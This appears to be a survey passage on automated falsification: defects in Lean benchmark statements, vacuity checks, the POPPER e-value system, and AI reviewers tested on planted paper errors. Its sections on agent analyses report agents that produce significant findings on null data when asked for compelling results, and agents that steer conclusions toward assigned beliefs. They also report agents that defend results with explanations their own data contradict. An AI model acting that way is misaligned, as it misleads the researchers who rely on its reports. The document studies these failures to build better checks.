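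The checks produced 4,833 findings, including 1,518 possible divisions by zero and 796 risky subtractions. Most are only warnings. In 398 cases, a proof that Lean could check showed that a statement was unprovable or vacuous, or that it rested on an unsound axiom. Half of these (199) came from ProverBench, a collection whose files contained axioms. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a solver could cite one instead of proving anything. Another 79 were counterexamples. The totals count a defect once for each version of a collection that contains it, so they can't be converted into an error rate for the benchmarks.

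Static checks raise false alarms when a condition rules out the danger but is written in a form the check doesn't recognize. Having a language model read the surrounding code removed 35% of the warnings on ProverBench and kept all the confirmed defects.

Language models did worse at judging whether a formal statement matched the original problem written in words. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems, many with known errors, and asked about six types of mismatch for each. GPT-5.2 had a recall of 91% but a precision of only 24%. It did best on wrong definitions and missing conditions, and worst on errors in the original problem, followed closely by translations that changed the meaning.

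The defects distort the scores of AI provers in both directions. Two provers had solved none of 20 problems with proven defects. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In another collection, many statements were weaker than the original problems and therefore easier to prove. Correcting these lowered the provers' scores.

Sometimes the original problem is wrong, and a faithful translation into Lean would preserve the mistake. One ProverBench problem gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1, this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. The formula has x and u the wrong way round. Swapping them gives x = 1 and y = 4, which satisfies the equation.

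### Statements that are too strong or too weak

If a translation makes a claim too strong, the result may be false, and a falsifier can show this by proving its negation. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build software and prove that it meets a formal specification, also lets agents challenge the benchmark itself. An agent can submit a machine-checked proof that no program could satisfy a requirement, that two or more requirements contradict each other, or that the benchmark's own reference program violates the specification. Without this option, the agent would lose points for failing an impossible task.

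A formal statement can also be stronger than its source without being false. *ProofVMM* (2026) reports an audit of a campaign to find faster ways of multiplying large numbers. In three of the campaign's targets, the formal statement omitted a condition that the original proposal depended on. Proving the formal version would also prove the original, but the proposal's argument isn't enough to prove the formal version.

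To expose a statement that is too weak, a falsifier has to show that the statement allows something it should rule out. Trying to prove the negation won't work, because a statement that is too weak is usually still true. *SWE-Proof* (2026) applies this approach to software repairs. An AI auditor tries to write a program that provably meets the formal specification but that any reader of the bug report would call wrong. If it succeeds, the specification is incomplete. A person or another system has to confirm the auditor's report before it counts as a verdict.

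A surprisingly easy proof can also reveal a weak statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of number 124 in a list of Erdős's problems. Nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof that the formal version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, so the proof does not answer his question.

### Hiding the conclusion

A vacuous theorem is an extreme case of a weak theorem. "If n is less than 3 and greater than 5, then n is prime" is true, because no such n exists. Anything follows from contradictory conditions, so Lean accepts the theorem.

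Real examples are harder to spot. One collection had a problem about a repeating sequence whose smallest period is N. The formal version required that no number below N be a period, but it included 0 among those numbers. Shifting a sequence by zero places never changes it, so 0 is always a period. No sequence could meet the conditions, so the theorem was vacuous.

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, test for contradictory conditions by replacing a statement's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder, Q, and rechecking the original proof in Lean. A proof that n is prime, for example, shouldn't also prove Q. If it does, it never used the conclusion, and the conditions are probably contradictory. Mei and Douglas also test whether Lean's simplest automatic methods can prove the statement, which catches conclusions such as "x = x".

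The test was developed after an AI judge passed a formula about the zeros of certain functions. The formula's condition on the order of the zeros contradicted its requirement that the list be complete. The judge had compared an English translation of the formal statement with the original and rated it faithful.

The test needs a finished proof, and it can miss a vacuous theorem. If the conditions are contradictory but the prover reaches the conclusion without using the contradiction, its proof will fail once Q replaces the conclusion, so the theorem will pass the test.

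Mei and Douglas combine the vacuity test with AI judges and a numerical check, which evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. A statement passes only if it fails none of the checks. They compared this combination with a single verdict from GPT-5.5 on three collections of statements that people had labelled correct or incorrect. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Collection | Method | Wrong statements caught | Correct statements flagged |
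|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | Combined checks | 98% | 45% |
| | GPT-5.5 alone | 90% | 18% |
| Graduate problems | Combined checks | 97% | 38% |
| | GPT-5.5 alone | 91% | 11% |
| Undergraduate problems | Combined checks | 93% | 15% |
| | GPT-5.5 alone | 87% | 8% |

The combined checks missed far fewer errors but raised about two to three times as many false alarms. This tradeoff makes sense for a library that other proofs will depend on, since Mei and Douglas would rather recheck a correct statement than let a wrong one in. It would make less sense if nearly all the statements were correct. In the special functions collection, which includes deliberate errors, 61% were wrong.

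Some apparent false alarms also turned out to be real defects. When experts reviewed the flags, they found 61 defects among graduate problems labeled "correct" and another 205 in a set of 617 statements from research projects that Mei and Douglas had assumed were all correct.

### Three false statements that an AI kept trying to prove

Zhang, Lee and Liu wrote about 30,000 lines of Lean on the theory of machine learning for *AI4SLT* (2026), with help from Claude Opus 4.5. Three of the statements they planned to prove were false, and all three had passed several rounds of review by the AI.

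One of the three statements used a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve. This works if the curve only falls and the rectangle is as high as the curve's left end. It fails for a curve such as 4x(1 − x) between 0 and 1, which starts and ends at zero but rises in between. The rectangle has zero area, while the area under the curve is 2/3. Another statement assumed a limit on how quickly the number of small balls needed to cover a set grows when their radius is halved, but its conditions guaranteed only that this number was finite.

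Lean never accepted a proof of any of the three. The agent kept reporting that the proofs were unfinished and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites, until a person constructed explicit counterexamples. The agent could have searched for counterexamples too, but it treated each failure as a problem with the proof. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person read every statement before anyone tries to prove it, that somebody look for counterexamples to any nontrivial inequality, and that repeated failure be a reason to recheck the statement.

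### An agent told to prove too much

The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture is that a certain family of curved spaces contains only the examples already known, called Wolf spaces. Mathematicians had proved it up to quaternionic dimension 4, or 16 ordinary dimensions. In *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (2026), Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues extended this result to quaternionic dimension 14, or 56 ordinary dimensions, with extensive help from AI models.

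They also wrote a partial version of the proof in Lean, about 240,000 lines long. Lean's library doesn't yet contain much of the geometry involved, so the formal theorem assumes up to 17 results from the literature. It also relies on about 500 new definitions. The team estimates that 40 to 50 of the roughly 500 would take significant work to verify, based on GPT-6 Astra's review of a sample of 50.

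The theorem could be vacuous because the definitions describe spaces that can't exist, or because some of the assumptions are false. If the assumptions contradicted each other, Lean would accept a proof of anything, including the conjecture in dimension 15, which the team's methods don't cover.

As a test, when the project still had 48 assumptions, the team gave a GPT-6 Astra agent several hours to prove the conjecture in dimension 15 or find a counterexample to one of the assumptions. A proof for dimension 15 would have shown the team where to look for a contradiction, but it wouldn't have been a refutation in itself, because the conjecture may well be true there.

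The agent didn't prove dimension 15, but when asked to attack the assumptions directly, it found that two of them were wrong. One was a faithful translation of a false statement in the literature, and the other didn't match its source. The team quickly fixed both. Deriving a contradiction from either in Lean would have been difficult, so an agent asked only to prove dimension 15 would probably have missed them.

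Daura Serrano and colleagues then reduced the 48 assumptions to 17 by proving the others in Lean, partly from the 17 that remained. An AI comparison of the formal proof with their manuscript also revealed small errors in the manuscript. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that formalizing a recent cryptography result revealed a gap in the original argument.

Nobody has yet constructed a Wolf space in Lean, so the definitions could in principle describe nothing. The team considers constructing an example in each dimension more important than removing further assumptions, because the examples would prove that the objects in the theorem exist.

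## Hypotheses tested on data

One counterexample refutes a formal statement, but not a claim such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a protein that immune cells use as a signal). A person with a very active ZAP70 gene might test low for interleukin-2 because something else suppresses it or because a lab made a mistake. The claim only predicts a tendency, and chance can hide a real tendency or create the appearance of one. A falsifier's verdicts on such claims can't be certain, but it may be able to limit how often they are wrong.

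### How POPPER works

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin et al., 2025) describes POPPER, a system of language-model agents named after the philosopher. Despite its name, POPPER tries to reject the null hypothesis (here, that ZAP70 does *not* regulate interleukin-2) rather than the user's hypothesis, which it confirms if the null is rejected. Its guarantee therefore limits false confirmations. If the guarantee holds, a hypothesis that passes has survived a severe test in Mayo's sense.

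POPPER repeats four steps:

1. A design agent proposes a test of something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, such as "ZAP70 activity is unrelated to the activity of interleukin-2 genes across tissues". The agent sees descriptions of the available tables and the results of earlier tests, but not the data (though the published prompt does include example rows).
2. A relevance checker, which is another language model, scores how strongly the test bears on the main hypothesis. POPPER discards tests with low scores.
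3. An execution agent writes and runs code on the data and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate, POPPER confirms the hypothesis. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a set limit.

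The conversion in step 4 is

e = k × p^(k−1)

where k is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, this becomes 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 1 gives an e-value of 0.5, 0.25 gives 1, and 0.01 gives 5.

An e-value is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a payout of k × p^(k−1) dollars averages exactly one dollar and the bet is fair. A gambler who reinvests everything in each round therefore still has one dollar on average, whenever the betting stops. If more than a tenth of such gamblers ended up with ten dollars or more, the average would be above one dollar. In general, the probability that a gambler reaches 1/α dollars is at most α.

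This flexibility makes each test less powerful. At α = 0.1, a single test can confirm a hypothesis only if its p-value is 0.0025 or lower, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary test. But someone who ran up to five independent ordinary tests and stopped at the first p-value below 0.1 would confirm 41% of false hypotheses.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with ZAP70. The e-values below are recomputed from their p-values with k = 0.5.

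| Test | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70 activity correlate with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that change ZAP70 activity also change interleukin-2 activity? | none (test failed) | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Do rare ZAP70 variants affect related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 30.7 |

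The published total of 30.78 matches, apart from rounding, only if the failed test counts as 0.5, as if its p-value had been 1. But the algorithm in the paper's appendix leaves failed tests out, which would make the total 61.5. Both totals are well above the threshold of 10, and counting a failure as 0.5 is the more cautious choice.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on three assumptions, and the agents can violate each of them. One is that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every individual test is true as well. The correlation test in the ZAP70 example arguably breaks this rule. ZAP70 is active mainly in certain immune cells, including the T cells that produce interleukin-2, so tissues with many T cells would show both even if the gene had no influence on the protein. Without that test, the product would be 5.8 if the failed test counts and 11.5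 if it doesn't, and the treatment of failures would decide the outcome. (Other evidence strongly supports a role for ZAP70, so POPPER's answer was probably right.)

Another assumption is that each e-value is valid given all the information the agents already have. Hiding the data from the design agent helps satisfy this assumption. But the execution agent looks at the data before it picks a statistical method, and the proof requires the method to be chosen without looking at the data. The proof also requires the agents' training to be independent of the data, but many of the tables are public, and a language model may have been trained on papers based on them.

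The last assumption is that the decision to stop depends only on the results so far. POPPER's stopping rule satisfies this, but a user who reran the system until a hypothesis passed would lose the guarantee.

### Trials on shuffled data

To measure false confirmations, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their datasets so that no real relationships remained. They tested three sets of hypotheses: one about genes that regulate interleukin-2, one about genes that regulate interferon-gamma (also an immune protein), and one from six fields including sociology and economics. They set α to 0.1 and used Claude Sonnet 3.5. The ranges cover all three sets.

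| Method | False hypotheses confirmed | True hypotheses confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 8–10% | 58–64% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method | 17–31% | 65–80% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13–34% | 61–90% |
| A single coding agent (ReAct) | 0–8% | 1–38% |

Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, assumes that the tests are independent and that nobody uses the results to decide when to stop, so its failure here isn't surprising. POPPER's highest error rate was 10.3%, slightly over the target but within the margin of error.

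The theorem doesn't apply when the agents produce invalid p-values. With the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER confirmed 78% of the interleukin-2 hypotheses on shuffled data.

Shuffling also makes the test easier than real use in one respect, because it removes misleading correlations, such as the one T cells create between ZAP70 and interleukin-2, along with genuine ones. A harder test would use the original data and genes that laboratory experiments have shown not to regulate the protein. The error rates of 8% to 10% are therefore good evidence that POPPER limits false positives due to chance, but weak evidence that it limits those due to confounding.

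POPPER failed to confirm more than a third of the true hypotheses. If half of 1,000 hypotheses were true and POPPER confirmed 60% of those and 10% of the rest, 650 would not pass, and 200 of them (31%) would be true. A hypothesis that doesn't pass has not been refuted, but the model that writes POPPER's summary is instructed to conclude "False" whenever the tests fail to reject the null hypothesis.

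A low error rate per hypothesis also doesn't mean that most confirmed hypotheses are true. If only 100 of the 1,000 were true, POPPER would confirm 60 true ones and 90 false ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest raising the threshold when testing many hypotheses. Under one standard procedure for e-values, accepting 50 of 1,000 hypotheses while keeping the average share of false ones to at most 10% would require an e-value of at least 200 for each, instead of 10. Huang and colleagues haven't tested how many true hypotheses would still pass.

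### Nine experts and 128 failures

Huang and colleagues also gave 18 interleukin-2 tasks, half of them on shuffled data, to nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians. POPPER's error rate and power were similar to theirs, but it worked 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. However, with nine tasks of each kind, even a difference between three and six correct answers would not have been statistically significant. Two participants rated themselves beginners at analysing genetic data. The study supports the claim about speed much better than the claim that POPPER is as good as an expert.

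A language model sorted 128 of POPPER's failures by cause, and the researchers agreed with 93% of the labels they checked. The most common causes were misinterpreted p-values (36%), tests too weak to settle the question (28%) and tests that didn't follow from the main hypothesis (17%). Only one failure involved invented data or results.

In one false confirmation, the design agent proposed a reasonable test of whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead looked at variants that affect RAB39A's own activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and turned their score into a tiny p-value that had no bearing on interleukin-2. The relevance checker couldn't have caught the mistake because it assesses only the proposed test, not the execution agent's code.

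### Can an agent's p-value be trusted?

Newer models also struggle to produce valid p-values. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 425 questions with real datasets and let them choose the statistical method. GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion on 93% of the easy tasks but only 58% of the hard ones, where the only options were to reject the null hypothesis or not. It reached the right conclusion and reported a p-value close to the reference on just 31% of the hard tasks. That 31% may understate its performance, because some questions have more than one defensible analysis. Other errors were clear. In a cancer dataset, for example, the model identified a few extreme values but still ran a linear regression, and it reported a relationship that those values had created. A rank-based test, which is less sensitive to extreme values, found no significant relationship.

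Even a correctly calculated p-value is misleading if an agent chose the analysis because of its result. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data with no effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from testing one preselected hypothesis. Some tried to correct for the number of analyses, but this didn't solve the problem because the set of analyses they corrected for also depended on the data.

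Gunsilius and colleagues' remedy relies on the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of what it found. They rerun it on many subsets of the data and record how often it picks the same analysis. They then calculate

λ = P(agent picks the analysis, given a favourable result) / P(agent picks the analysis)

By Bayes' theorem, the corrected p-value is λ × p. If the agent is twice as likely to pick an analysis when it looks favourable (λ = 2), a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, the correction brought false findings down to about 5%. The correction doesn't account for a person rewriting the prompt after seeing the results.

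POPPER's design prevents much of this searching because the agent that chooses the question can't see the answers. Its execution agent could still search for a favourable method, but Huang and colleagues found no sign of this in the failures they examined.

### Opposite conclusions from the same data

In the April 2026 demonstration by Fa and Culjak, one agent linked vitamin D to depression and the other found no link, but the prompts already contained much of the disagreement. The first agent had to use the survey's weights and adjust for income, education, smoking and several other factors. The second had to ignore the survey design and adjust for little more than age and sex. If an agent got the "wrong" result, it had to try one more defensible analysis. The demonstration shows how easily a person can steer an agent, but not whether agents would disagree without such detailed instructions.

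An AI agent's assigned belief can affect what it concludes from data. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents only a short statement of belief and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report. On all four questions studied, agents with opposing beliefs reached different conclusions. For example, agents with pro-immigration views tended to find that immigration increases support for the welfare state, while agents with anti-immigration views tended to find the reverse. The average gap between their estimates was 72% of the gap between human research teams with the same opposing views. When the data were shuffled to remove any real effect, the gap between agents shrank by more than half but did not disappear.

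The gap arose partly because the agents interpreted early results differently. When simple models suggested that immigration slightly reduces support for welfare, an anti-immigration agent treated this as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Both responses are reasonable, so a reviewer who sees only the final report has little to object to. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and a majority of three experts passed 31 of the 40 they examined.

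Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a weaker effect of belief. In 4,946 analyses of three datasets, calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, but explicit encouragement to search for support made a large one. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most aggressive prompt than with the sceptical one. An AI auditor that read the full record of each analysis narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Miao and colleagues' agents may have been more sensitive to belief because they had to try 100 models before choosing, which gave them more chances to find one that fit the belief.

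Agents that work independently can also disagree much as human teams do. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports this for 150 Claude Code agents that tested six hypotheses on stock market data.

One response is to report the whole range of results. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", the probability that a plausible analysis would support a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. Agents estimate it by running many analyses, at about $1.68 each. In the immigration study done by human teams, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the range. This suggests selective reporting, though the teams may also have considered analyses that the agents didn't.

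### A refutation attempt with every claim

Fa and Culjak propose that every claim should come with its best attempted refutation. The agent that produced an analysis would also look for other explanations and run the checks most likely to overturn the result. Journals would require an analysis package that reviewers can run, and would encourage reviewers to try to refute the main claim with their own agents.

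They haven't tested the proposal, and their demonstration reveals a difficulty. An agent told to refute the vitamin D finding could easily have produced the "no link" analysis, and a hurried editor might have accepted it even though its confidence interval included the effect it was supposed to rule out. An analysis refutes a claimed effect only if its interval excludes that effect and its assumptions are at least as credible as the original ones. Without these requirements, automated attacks will produce false alarms as easily as automated analyses produce false findings.

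Authors could attach a weak attempt to refute their claims, and for most observational research nobody has measured how severe such attempts are. Even so, a record of what an author's agent tried would give reviewers more to evaluate than a polished report alone.

### General claims that fail elsewhere

Some scientific claims are easier to refute because they predict the same pattern under all conditions. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, tested whether AI agents check such claims against their own data. The agents used a physics simulation to find a way to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, by when their light reaches a detector in ice. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini models, the agent's result held up under the conditions it had tested, but the agent defended the result with an explanation that its own data contradicted.

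Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, claimed that light from electrons always arrives more spread out in time than light from muons. Its own data showed the opposite at distances of 20 and 25 metres.

Three of the Claude runs contained a subtler mistake. The agents measured the share of light that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event's duration. At 10 metres this share was higher for electrons (92%, against 69% for muons), and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial flash. But electron events contained about eight times as many light particles, so a few late arrivals often stretched the total duration and pushed most of the light into the first quarter. Within a fixed window of one nanosecond, muons had the higher share, 37% against 17%.

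An agent could be honest in one part of an analysis and still make such mistakes in another. Eulig gave five agents a false statement about the particles, and all five rejected it after looking at the data. But one then defended its choice of measurement with figures that its own tables contradicted.

Eulig proposes a simple check:

1. Find the agent's explanation for its result.
2. Work out which direction the result should take under conditions that the agent didn't use to support the claim.
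3. Look up the data for those conditions, or run the simulation once more.
4. If the prediction fails, send the claim to a person for review.

The check flagged four of the seven bad explanations. Recalculating the results with a measurement already known to work flagged the other three, but a researcher looking for something new won't have one. Eulig designed both checks after seeing the seven cases, so their success on those cases doesn't predict how many errors they would catch elsewhere. A wrong explanation can also make correct predictions under every condition tested.

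### Reanalysis or a new experiment

Eulig's simulation could produce new data on demand, but POPPER currently only reanalyses existing tables. Fa and Culjak argue that this leaves the main problem unsolved. More analysis can show that a correlation depends on questionable choices, but often it can't show what causes the correlation. For example, low vitamin D might contribute to depression, or depressed people might spend less time in the sun. Randomly assigning people to take vitamin D would help distinguish the two.

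*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) measured how well agents use the chance to run new experiments. An agent had to determine a material's thermal properties using a simulator that sometimes left out important physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample. It received data from one heating experiment, could design four more, and had to give a range for each property that it was 95% sure contained the true value. When the simulator was missing physics, Claude Opus 5.5's ranges contained the true value only 62% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 99% for Claude Fable 5.2.

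The two successful models designed experiments in which the flaw hardly mattered. In one practice task, the material conducted heat better as it got hotter, but the simulator did not account for this. Opus heated the sample strongly every time and estimated a conductivity of 1.2, with a range from 0.80 to 1.75. Astra used both strong and gentle heating and got the correct value, 0.70.

Testing predictions would not have exposed the error. On every task with missing physics, Opus predicted a hidden measurement within its stated range, even though many of its estimates of the material's properties were wrong. A falsifier that only checks whether a model predicts new data of the same kind could therefore pass a wrong explanation.

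Some results from the same study favour reanalysis. Opus could have got almost the right answer in the conductivity task, 0.71, by extrapolating from its existing experiments to zero heating. With its reasoning effort set to maximum, its ranges contained the truth 93% of the time, mostly because it chose more carefully which data to trust, and it ran a gentle experiment in only 18% of cases. But it could choose among several experiments it had designed, which someone with a single old dataset can't do. The "real" material was also just a more detailed simulation, so these experiments avoided the expense and practical difficulties of laboratory work.

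POPPER's evaluation also depended on new experiments. Huang and colleagues used a laboratory study that had switched genes on or off in human T cells to learn which genes affect the two immune proteins. POPPER confirmed about 60% of the regulators they selected from that study, using existing tables. This can help biologists decide which genes to test first, but they would lose the other 40% if they dropped every gene that failed.

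## Research papers with planted errors

Researchers measure a checker's recall on research papers by planting errors in them. They can't confirm a catch by running the paper, as they could with a faulty program, so a person or another AI model has to read the checker's report and decide whether it describes the planted error. In most of these experiments, an AI model does this.

### A codebook for policy papers

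Between January and April 2026, the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich used AI to produce 1,000 economics papers about the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. Having experts read them all would have cost too much, so nobody knew how good the papers were. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well AI systems, which they call verifiers, can find the errors in place of experts.

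They first wrote the CRED codebook (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which classifies the serious errors a policy evaluation can contain. Their results use version 0.92, and they expect to keep revising it. They believe it covers the most important errors but don't claim it covers all of them.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott describe an imaginary paper whose statements are each either true or false, and which a verifier should be able to check. Its authors say they downloaded several years of US Census Bureau data, ran a two-way fixed effects regression and found that a policy raised some outcome by 15 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.02. The regression removes both lasting differences between places and changes over time that affect every place alike.

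Suppose someone plants an error by changing the standard error in the results table to 9 points. The 15-point estimate is then 15/9, or about 1.7, standard errors from zero, for a p-value of about 0.10. The table now contradicts the text, and a verifier can detect this with one division.

The main CRED test measures recall on papers with one error each. Smaller tests use papers with two errors or run the same verifier repeatedly.

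### Planting an error and scoring a catch

Other researchers have planted errors in a wider range of fields. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and particle physics. Their method has five steps:

1. A program scans the paper's source for places that could hold an error, such as an equation, a proof or a paragraph that makes a claim.
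2. A language model picks some of these places, writes the altered text and explains why it is wrong.
3. A program discards edits that change nothing, overlap with another edit or break the formatting.
4. A second language model discards edits that look like typos or aren't really errors, such as a new value for a parameter that is still within its allowed range.
5. The remaining edits go into a single copy of the paper.

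A reviewing system gets credit for an error only if one of its comments quotes roughly the right passage and a judge model classifies the comment as explaining the same mistake. Nguyen and colleagues read 40 of the planted errors themselves and considered 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors, so even a perfect reviewer would probably score below 100%.

*ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents that write and check papers, shows how small planted errors can be. One edit changed "not significant at 20% noise" to "significant at every noise rate" in an abstract. Another widened a claim about one dataset to "both datasets". Others swapped citations so that a sentence cited a paper that doesn't support it. A reader can catch the first two errors by comparing the abstract with the results, but the swapped citations are hard to catch without knowing the cited papers.

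A checker can also reject flawed work for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, test for this with long solutions to difficult questions instead of whole papers. Their five datasets contain the following material, counting only the samples that experts considered reliable:

| Dataset | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | AI solutions to medical questions, annotated by experts | 222 |
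| GPQA Diamond Plus | Correct solutions to science questions, and flawed ones written by experts | 382 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Correct and flawed AI solutions to questions about theorems | 190 |
| Python650 | AI arguments for and against proposed programs, annotated by experts | 1,266 |
| CELS | AI answers on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, annotated sentence by sentence | 372 answers (4,022 sentences) |

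A model has to classify a solution as correct or flawed. If the solution is flawed, the model must identify the error, and a judge model compares its answer with the expert's. One part of Python650 contains only arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify what is wrong with it. The model has to flag these arguments as flawed even though their conclusions are true.

Recchia and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and found that performance varied between datasets. They consider this variation useful because a model that does badly on a dataset can stand in for a human overseer in experiments on supervising more capable AI systems.

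### Models, instructions and tools

A verifier consists of a language model, its instructions, and any tools or fixed procedures used with it. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott compared 80 such combinations. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured how much each part of a verifier matters by planting 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a slightly changed decimal in the abstract, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100.

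When given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. A 978-line prompt that spelled out what to check raised the share caught to 53% for Claude and 37% for Gemini, but GPT-5.5 stayed at 61%.

Claude Code, which runs Claude Opus 4.7 with tools, went from 29% with the short prompt to 61% with the long one. With the short prompt it read the paper and replied without running code, although it could have. With the long prompt it wrote and ran 21 scripts in total. It never retrieved a cited paper with either prompt, although it could access the preprint server.

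Zubeldia and colleagues' system, Skepthical, always performs such steps. One module retrieves cited papers and compares them with the claims they are supposed to support. A second checks equations with computer algebra, a third recalculates numbers in Python, and several language models look for other problems. The table gives the percentage of errors caught by the three strongest systems, two of which used the long prompt.

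| Field and system | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics: GPT-5.5 | 18 | 80 | 76 | 73 | 61 |
| Astrophysics: Claude Code | 27 | 91 | 71 | 56 | 61 |
| Astrophysics: Skepthical | 47 | 80 | 74 | 82 | 71 |
| Machine learning: GPT-5.5 | 58 | 91 | 91 | 84 | 81 |
| Machine learning: Claude Code | 60 | 87 | 71 | 76 | 73 |
| Machine learning: Skepthical | 53 | 91 | 78 | 84 | 77 |

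Reading the cited papers helped a great deal in astrophysics but not in machine learning, probably because the models already knew the machine learning literature. Skepthical's overall lead in astrophysics shrank to within the margin of error when Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a more concise version of the long prompt. With that prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 69% of the astrophysics errors.

### Rapid progress on recall and price

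The first "reasoning" models, from about early 2025, found around 30% of the errors in the CRED benchmark. By February 2026 the best models found about 83%, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol, a version of OpenAI's coding agent, found 99%.

The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year, and the cost of finding a fifth of them fell more than 400-fold in eight months.

Results on other benchmarks are lower, though the models are also older. In *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), language models inserted errors that undermine a paper's main claims, and GPT-5 identified 39% of them when it could name ten suspicious passages. The best system in Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on one passage at a time with a running summary of the paper, and caught 71.6% of errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), GPT-5.5 caught 71 of 100 errors in ten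 psychology papers.

The people who plant the errors also decide how hard they are to find. Litvak's first set was immediately too easy for the models to be a useful benchmark, so Litvak made it harder, partly by deleting important information instead of inserting mistakes. Codex's 99% recall on CRED therefore depends on the difficulty of the planted errors as well as on Codex's ability. The rise from 30% is better evidence of progress, because it compares old and new models on the same benchmark.

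Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that ensembles made largely of open-weight models are highly cost-effective. Combining models also helped in two other experiments. Nguyen and colleagues' six models, some of them small and cheap, together found 83.3% of the errors, 11.7 percentage points more than the best one alone. In Litvak's experiment, the general-purpose models together found 91 errors, and adding two commercial review tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

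Pooling also produces far more comments to read. The eleven systems in Litvak's results table made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. GPT-5.5 alone made 51 comments per paper and cost about 30 cents per paper. At that rate, checking 1,000 papers would cost about $300, but someone would have to sort through 51,000 comments. Refine.ink, one of the commercial tools, cost about $50 per paper and caught only 57 errors, though it found the most errors that no other system caught.

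### When a paper has more than one error

Recall on CRED falls when a paper contains more than one error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 18 configurations on papers with two errors. A verifier may stop looking once it has found something serious, much as Claude Opus 4.8 tended to stop after writing two tests for a faulty Python library. Zubeldia and colleagues planted four errors in each altered copy and found that blatant errors didn't noticeably distract the reviewers from subtle ones. But they had no copies with a single error, so they couldn't tell whether other errors lower recall.

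A verifier's detection rate per error matters because real papers often contain several mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used a GPT-5 checker that counted an average of 4.66 mistakes per published AI paper. A verifier with an independent 99% chance of catching each of five errors would catch all five 95% of the time. At 80% per error, it would catch all five only 33% of the time.

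Language models are also partly random, so a verifier can report an error in one run and miss it in the next. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott built deterministic steps into their verifiers to reduce this variation and tested ten configurations with repeated runs. These tests and the two-error tests don't yet include all the newest models, so the 99% figure shouldn't be applied to papers with several errors.

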